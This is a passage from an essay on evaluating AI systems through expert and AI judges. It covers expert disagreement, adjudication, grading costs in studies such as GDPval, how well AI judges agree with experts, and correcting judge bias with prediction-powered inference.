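This study is also the best evidence against the view that a researcher's verdict is as good as that of experts who disagree. Some sessions used GPT-4-turbo as the counsellor with minimal instructions, and others used the same model with a procedure that made it reflect the client's words before asking questions. The experts preferred the structured version, giving it an average overall rating of 3.22 out of 5, against 2.39 for the minimal one. Three of the study's four AI judges rated the minimal version higher.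 GPT-5.5, for example, gave it 4.61 and the structured version 4.14. The AI judges were far more consistent than any single expert on most scales, but that didn't make them agree with the panel. The study had no real clients, so it can't prove that the panel was right.

### What an average hides

Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel, but differences of principle don't, because they aren't errors around a shared standard. Suppose ten psychiatrists rate two replies. They all give the first a 3 because it is mediocre. The second recommends a therapist but never says that it comes from an AI, so five psychiatrists give it a 4 and five give it a 2. Both replies average 3, although nobody thinks the second deserves a 3.

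Recruiting 40 psychiatrists would make the average of 3 more precise but no more meaningful. The average also depends on which psychiatrists agree to take part. If seven of the ten had been strict about disclaimers, it would have been 2.6.

Researchers can distinguish noise from differences in standards by having experts rate some replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier marks. If the experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own marks but still differ from their colleagues, they are probably using different standards.

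In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, though the rest moved by just one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages could be based on as few as eight.

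Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model imitate each of nine experts. They gave it a description of the expert's background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model more accurate for one expert and less accurate for seven. Perhaps the experts don't score the way they say they do, or the model was too weak to use the criteria. If the first explanation is right, the psychiatrists' interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because the psychiatrists also explained their approaches after they finished rating.

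### Votes and adjudicators

A majority vote is the easiest remedy for disagreement, but it needs at least three judges, and 94 per cent of the HealthBench cases had only two. Even with three, any two who think alike will decide every case. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items. The author and one clinician agreed on 47, while the two clinicians agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47). The majority verdict therefore closely followed the author's, and the paper sensibly uses the two clinicians as its main reference instead.

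A majority of quick readers can also miss what a careful reader would find. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on detecting false claims in medical text, first-pass annotators mostly agreed that passages had no error, while the medical experts and fact checkers who came later mostly agreed that the passages they reviewed did. The groups saw different sets of passages, though, so the contrast doesn't measure how often the first readers were wrong.

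In adjudication, a senior expert or a discussion settles the cases where experts disagree. This makes sense when there is a fact to establish. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of AI-written clinical notes. A note either preserved an instruction about emergency care or it didn't, so if two clinicians disagree, one of them has made a mistake that an adjudicator can correct. But clinicians can reasonably differ about whether a note is complete enough, and the paper advises keeping a record of that disagreement.

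Jafari and colleagues reject adjudication for their psychiatrists because it would force someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. This is a fair objection to forcing a verdict on disclaimers, but an adjudicator who asked why one psychiatrist gave a 2 and another a 4 would soon have found the gap in the scale. The discussion is therefore worth having even if nobody changes their mind.

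An AI adjudicator is cheaper but hard to check. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how urgently patients need care, showed GPT-5.4 how physicians had split on ambiguous cases before asking for its own answer. In 77 of the 165 cases where physicians clearly favoured one answer, GPT-5.4 chose another. Those choices may reflect the minority's reasons or may be wrong, and nobody can tell which without an independent correct answer.

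### One accountable expert

A company can avoid disagreement between experts by letting one person decide. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator" who can take advice but has the final word on quality. Developers then get quick answers and a single standard to meet, and one person is accountable for the result, whereas nobody is accountable for an average of several experts' judgments.

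The danger is that the result depends on whom the company appoints. The strictest of the three psychiatrists would have sent back nearly every reply for lacking a disclaimer, including many that the safety-first psychiatrist would have passed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists who used the same guidelines showed only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful, so the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement the researchers took as correct.

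Relying on one expert is therefore a good way to develop a narrow product, but a poor basis for telling the public that it is safe. According to hamel.dev, a company working in several cultures may need more than one expert. Even a single expert should occasionally regrade old cases without seeing their earlier grades, because if their standard drifts, the product will seem to get better or worse when it hasn't changed.

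### Reporting the spread

Researchers who have several ratings can publish all of them instead of only the average. "Five of ten psychiatrists gave this reply a 4 and five gave it a 2" is much more informative than "3.0". Publishing every rating also protects an AI system from an unfair mark, because an answer that matches the view of a respectable minority isn't necessarily wrong.

Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree sharply about a kind of reply, the system should handle such replies more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. But they point out that caution can also do harm. A chatbot that ends a supportive conversation and tells the user to see a professional may do the most harm to people who can't afford one.

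A spread still isn't a decision. The chatbot has to send one reply, and someone has to choose whether it will include the disclaimer.

### Separate standards

Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to declare their clinical approach before rating, so that each rating can be labeled with that approach. A system could then have one score from psychiatrists who put safety first and another from those who care most about keeping people engaged. Lin and colleagues similarly want AI judges to represent several expert views rather than imitate one supposedly correct expert.

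This works best when the setting determines which standard applies. A Scottish clinic can score advice on blood thinners against the Scottish threshold, and a crisis line can choose psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. Choosing a standard is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be in crisis or just curious.

Experts may not score in the way they describe, so their stated approaches also need checking. If those approaches do affect their scores, psychiatrists who state the same one should agree with each other more than with the rest. Testing this requires several psychiatrists for each approach, and the study by Jafari and colleagues had only one for each.

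When the experts' standards can't all apply, the developer has to choose between them. Averaging the scores is also a choice, and it may produce a standard that no expert holds. The developer should at least say which experts set the standard and what the others objected to. Sometimes a better reply makes the choice unnecessary. For example, a chatbot that recommends a therapist and adds one sentence saying that it is an AI and not a professional should satisfy both of the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers.

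## What does expert judgement cost, and what can replace part of it?

A developer who wants separate scores from psychiatrists of each outlook has to pay several psychiatrists per outlook, and pay them again whenever the model changes. Few can afford this, so most teams have to decide which judgements need a professional and which they can leave to an AI judge or someone who charges less.

### What professionals charge

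Published pay rates vary widely, even within medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians with at least five years of practice $4 per item, equivalent to 72 seconds of work at the US rate in the other study.

Specialists who have to read a whole record cost far more. The 13 oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* (2025) took an average of 46.5 minutes to read one patient's notes and work out which treatment the guidelines recommend. At $500 an hour, that is nearly $390 per patient. Two oncologists separately assessed each of 11 patients and chose the same treatment for about seven, so even at this price a single reading doesn't guarantee the right answer.

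Long answers are also slow to mark. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 European business problems that 47 experienced managers and other specialists had written from their own work. Two experts separately marked all six answers to each problem, each taking about five hours per set, for a total of more than 4,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost over $400,000, although the experts received a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries instead.

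Experts' hourly rates don't account for work that goes unused. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. A clinician first picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes, then wrote criteria. The rubric counted only if an AI judge using it scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. About half passed.

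Shah and colleagues put the cost of each accepted rubric at $29.50, for 17.7 minutes of clinician time at $100 an hour. But the clinicians spent 919 hours in all, and the study used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, so at that rate each rubric used cost about $56. The work also took five months, long enough for a developer to replace the model.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows what expert grading costs on a large scale. It covers 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and financial analysis, that have high total wages and involve mostly computer work. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model plays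 a police firearms coordinator who has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's. They saw the request, any attached files, and the two pieces of work without labels. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

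Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a given task the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, so grading cost about a quarter as much. Both dollar figures use the occupation's median wage, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people this experienced probably charge more.

Each model produced three versions of every task, and three experts graded each version. At $86 per comparison, the 1,980 comparisons for each model would cost about $170,000. The comparisons probably took less time than this estimate assumes, since an expert who has already graded a task knows what to look for, but the experts' rates were probably higher.

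Recruiting experts also takes staff time. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten were accepted to write tasks. Even if screening took only half an hour of staff time per applicant, OpenAI would have spent at least five hours for each person it accepted.

### Why five points matter

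OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, for people who can't pay for experts. It agreed with a human expert 65.7 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. (If one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement.) There are several reasons not to treat the grader as another expert, even though the gap is only about five points.

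Raw agreement is a weak test here, as it was for the AI judge compared with the law professors. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5 per cent of the time, so unless ties were common, a program that always chose the professional's work would have agreed with them on more than 80 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A company choosing between two good models needs a grader that does well on hard comparisons.

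The grader's errors may also be biased in one direction. It agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism, since a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also disagree with the experts. But even a slight bias could change the result. GPT-5 beat the professional 39.0 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's older o3 did so 35.2 per cent of the time. If a grader wrongly scored five losses as wins in every 100 GPT-5 comparisons, its agreement with experts would fall by only five points, but GPT-5's win rate would rise by five points, which is more than its 3.8-point lead over o3.

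Experts have biases too, but their biases differ, so they partly cancel out when each task gets nine comparisons. Running the same automated grader nine times would mostly repeat the same bias.

The grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and the 65.7 per cent figure excludes them. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and processed sounds other than speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by experts and say the grader isn't a full substitute for it.

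### AI judges since 2024

AI judges have improved a lot since researchers began comparing them with professionals. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists 25 questions each from their own field. The experts chose the better of two answers to each question, one by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The experts earned $75 each, or $3 a question, and a comparison group of lay people earned about $12 an hour.

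*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, December 2026) reports a similar check on a much stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas for AI research on six qualities, including importance and novelty, without knowing which system had produced each idea.

| Study | AI judge | AI judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | GPT-4 | 64% | 75% |
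| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | GPT-4 | 60% | 72% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Grader based on GPT-5 | 66% | 71% |
| Arnal and colleagues | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The last two rows are correlations, and the tasks are all different, so the figures can only be compared within a row. Still, AI judges went from clearly worse than a second expert to about as good or better.

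The 2024 study is most useful for showing what GPT-4 missed as a judge. One dietitian objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like these and gave more weight to whether the answer followed instructions. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could take in.

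Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25. On the mental health questions about clarity, the same instruction cut agreement from 70 to 40 per cent, but there were only about ten such questions, so the drop represents about three answers. The study is too small to show whether such instructions help.

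The business study shows that a judge can rank models much as experts do and still give them the wrong marks. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. By this measure, DeepSeek agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, and its average scores put all six models in the same order as the experts' did. But it exaggerated the differences between the models, giving the best, Fable 5, 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst, Mistral Large, 2.72 where they gave 3.04. With a pass mark of 3, the experts would narrowly pass Mistral Large and DeepSeek would fail it. A company could have used DeepSeek to find the best of the six models, but not to decide whether any of them was good enough.

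Arnal and colleagues think the exaggerated scores explain the high correlation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. DeepSeek is probably also more consistent than any one expert. When two experts disagree, either may have made a mistake, and a more consistent judge adds fewer mistakes of its own. In Rwanda, too, AI judges agreed with each other more than doctors did, without matching the doctors.

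### Is GPT-6 Astra as good as an expert?

The same reasoning helps interpret GPT-6 Astra's 0.59. In the average score of a very large panel of experts, individual errors would cancel out. If two experts correlate at 0.57 and their errors are independent, each correlates with that average at √0.57, or about 0.75. Astra's correlation with it is 0.59 / √0.57, or about 0.78, which is slightly better than one expert's. The average of three experts would reach 0.89, clearly better than Astra.

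That assumes Astra's 0.59 is its typical correlation with one expert at a time. If it is a correlation with the three experts' average, which is easier to match, Astra's correlation with the ideal panel drops to about 0.66, and a single expert would be the better judge. Matching one expert is a weak standard when individual experts are unreliable, as with the test for replacing a lawyer with an AI judge.

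The study also couldn't show whether Astra favours its own work, because Astra had generated all 72 ideas and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. A fairer test would also include ideas from other models and from people.

Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other on one quality, soundness, which means whether an idea's argument holds together. The experts also agreed least on this quality. In another part of the study, Liu and colleagues had systems write up the same ideas in more detail. The AI judges' average soundness score for one system rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, though the core ideas hadn't changed. The AI judge seems weakest at spotting flaws in arguments that look complete, which is where a professional is most valuable.

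### What experts have to tell the judge

An AI judge may also fail simply because nobody has told it what the experts care about. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks the sources AI systems cite when they answer questions about the news. Senior experts explained what was wrong with real AI replies, and a small team turned the explanations into written standards. Two other experts used the standards to label sources, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team adjusted the judge until it reproduced labels like these, and tested it on sources it hadn't seen.

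For comparison, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges from a short description of the task. The agents saw example replies and sources but none of the experts' labels. The judge with expert guidance also used Claude Code.

| Judge | Agreement with experts on which sources were bad (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with expert guidance | 0.79 |
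| Codex without it | 0.30 |
| Claude Code without it | 0.03 |

The difference between 0.79 and 0.03 is large, especially for the same underlying tool, but the test partly measured whether the unguided judges could guess the experts' definition of a bad source, so it doesn't show that Claude was unable to recognise one. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. They had also settled some fine distinctions, such as flagging the Chinese state news agency Xinhua but not the BBC, which gets public money but controls its own reporting. The unguided judges rated sources from 1 to 5 on scales they had made up.

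Giving an unguided agent only the written standards would help show how much of the gain came from them and how much from adjusting the judge against labelled examples. If most of the gain came from the standards, a team could save money by paying experts to explain their judgements carefully and asking them for fewer labels.

The guided judge did much worse on whole replies. Its scores for a reply's overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores, though this was still better than the unguided judges' 0.16 and 0.14. Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and most of them work for Forum AI, a company that builds judges of this kind. The guidance also requires a lot of experts' time. The company has spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across its subjects, and each new subject needs its own experts and standards.

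### Correcting an AI judge

A biased AI judge can still save money if researchers correct for its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general way to do this for machine predictions in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to AI judges. Experts score a small random sample of outputs, and the AI judge scores every output, including the sample. Researchers then subtract the AI judge's average error on the sample from its overall average score.

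Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of an AI system's 2,000 replies a pharmacist would pass. Each judgement costs $37.50, enough for 15 minutes at $150 an hour. Having one pharmacist judge every reply costs $75,000, or $225,000 if the criteria are vague enough to need a panel of three. Having one pharmacist judge 200 replies chosen at random costs $7,500.

The AI judge passes 82 per cent of all replies. In the random sample of 200, it passes 81 per cent and the pharmacists pass 70 per cent, so its pass rate is 11 points too high.

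corrected pass rate = 82 − (81 − 70) = 71 per cent

The correction is only as good as the sample, so the clinic also needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from sampling. With *n* replies in the sample and *N* in total, the formula is:

standard error = √(variance of (judge − expert) / *n* + variance of judge / *N*)

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so "judge − expert" is 0 whenever the two agree. If they differ on 21 per cent of the sample, its variance is 0.21 − 0.11², or 0.198. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The standard error is then √(0.198/200 + 0.148/2,000), which is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. (The formula treats the 200 and the 2,000 as separate samples, a small simplification that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

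| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, uncorrected | 82% | 0.9 | 80–84% | $0 |
| Experts on 200 replies | 70% | 3.2 | 64–76% | $7,500 |
| Same 200, plus a judge that differs from experts on 21% | 71% | 3.3 | 65–77% | $7,500 |
| Same 200, plus a judge that differs from experts on 13% | 71% | 2.6 | 66–76% | $7,500 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest interval and the wrong answer, and marking more replies wouldn't remove its bias.

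Before correction, both judges overstate the pass rate by 11 points, but the weaker judge's errors are more scattered. It passes 32 replies in the sample that the pharmacists fail, and fails 10 that they pass. The better judge makes 24 errors of the first type and only two of the second. A consistent bias is easy to subtract, but scattered errors add noise. The weaker judge adds so much noise that the clinic learns nothing beyond what the 200 expert judgements already showed. To match the better judge's standard error of 2.6 with experts alone, the clinic would need about 317 expert judgements, so using that judge saves roughly $4,400.

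The AI judge costs very little. In *JHealthBench-L*, the commercial models cost $60 in total, which covered the judging and some of the answers. Writing and reviewing 80 test cases took physicians about 80 hours and cost 860,000 yen.

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving a judge less weight when it follows the experts less closely. In this example, the weaker judge would get about half weight, and the standard error would fall to about 2.9. That is slightly better than using the experts alone, but the gain hardly justifies building a judge. Savings in practice are often modest. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that on one set of tasks, earlier versions of the method gave intervals 91 to 93 per cent as wide as those from human labels alone, and its own version gave intervals 85 per cent as wide. Researchers using only experts would need about 38 per cent more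 expert judgements to match that 85 per cent.

The method works only if the sample is random. If the pharmacists read only replies that looked suspicious, the judge's average error on those would be a poor guide to its error on the rest. The clinic also can't use the same 200 replies both to improve the judge's instructions and to measure its errors, because the judge would look more accurate than it is. When the clinic changes the AI system or the judge, it should draw a new sample, because a judge that scores one model's replies too high may score another's too low.

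Correcting the average doesn't identify individual mistakes, as with the lay raters' totals. Even the better judge would pass about 240 of the 2,000 replies that a pharmacist would fail. A random sample can also miss rare dangers, so it makes sense to spend some of the budget on a separate set of risky cases, such as replies about blood thinners, and to leave those out of the pass rate.

### Dividing the work

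Shah and colleagues point out that marking with a rubric involves writing the criteria and applying them, and that a clinician or an AI can do either job. They consider marking most valid when clinicians do both, but too expensive to repeat for every version. Having clinicians apply AI-written criteria wastes their time on the less valuable job.

Experts' time is best spent writing material that other judges can reuse, such as rubrics. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe and scored ten notes per case for each version, so they used a $56 rubric to judge 70 notes, at a rubric cost of about 80 cents per note. Testing more versions with the same rubric would lower that cost further.

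An AI can write a rubric for two cents. In tests of the first four versions of Hyperscribe, which writes notes of medical consultations, rankings based on AI-written rubrics agreed with a clinician's rankings less than another clinician's did. In tests of the last three, they agreed as much or more. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better AI rubrics and partly to better notes, which had become hard for anyone to rank. Their figures show that about two-thirds of the change came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study, and the notes were judged only on how faithfully they recorded a consultation, not on whether the care was right. AI-written rubrics seem good enough for checking that a new version hasn't become worse, as long as clinicians also write rubrics for some of the same cases.

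The right division also changes as a system gets closer to real users.

| Stage | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Who audits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Researcher, after talking to a professional | Researcher | A professional looks at a few of the best outputs | Development team |
| Regular development | Professionals, with AI drafts for extra cases | AI judge | Professionals mark a random sample; a researcher reruns questions and looks for bias in the judge | Development team, with one accountable expert |
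| Before release | Professionals, plus users for whether the output is usable | AI judge for most criteria, professionals for safety, users for usability | Professionals who had no part in building the system | Someone responsible for the people it will affect |
| After release | The same people, who add criteria when something goes wrong | AI judge | Professionals check a random sample and every serious complaint | The same person, with the power to withdraw it |

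For low-stakes work, a team can give several of these jobs to one person. If a system summarises meetings for people who were there, the users will catch most of the errors, and paying outside experts would cost more than the mistakes would. One employee could instead write the criteria, check 50 summaries against the AI judge's marks and approve the release.

A system that tells patients how much of a drug to take needs much more separation of roles. Pharmacists should write the dosing criteria, and different pharmacists should try them out, because people who wrote a rule know what they meant by it and may not notice that it's unclear. Goldfarb and colleagues had their standards tried out by different people in the same way. Two pharmacists should independently mark every reply in the safety sample, with a third to settle disagreements. The AI judge can mark everything else, but its approval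 shouldn't be enough to clear a reply about a dangerous drug.

In a hospital, the decision to release the system could be made by the chief pharmacist, who answers for medication errors and doesn't gain from selling the system. Neither the AI judge nor the developer should make that decision alone. A pass rate of 71 per cent might be fine for drafts that a pharmacist corrects before anyone else sees them, but far too low for messages that go straight to patients. Before seeing any results, the chief pharmacist should set the required pass rate and list the errors that would block release regardless of that rate.
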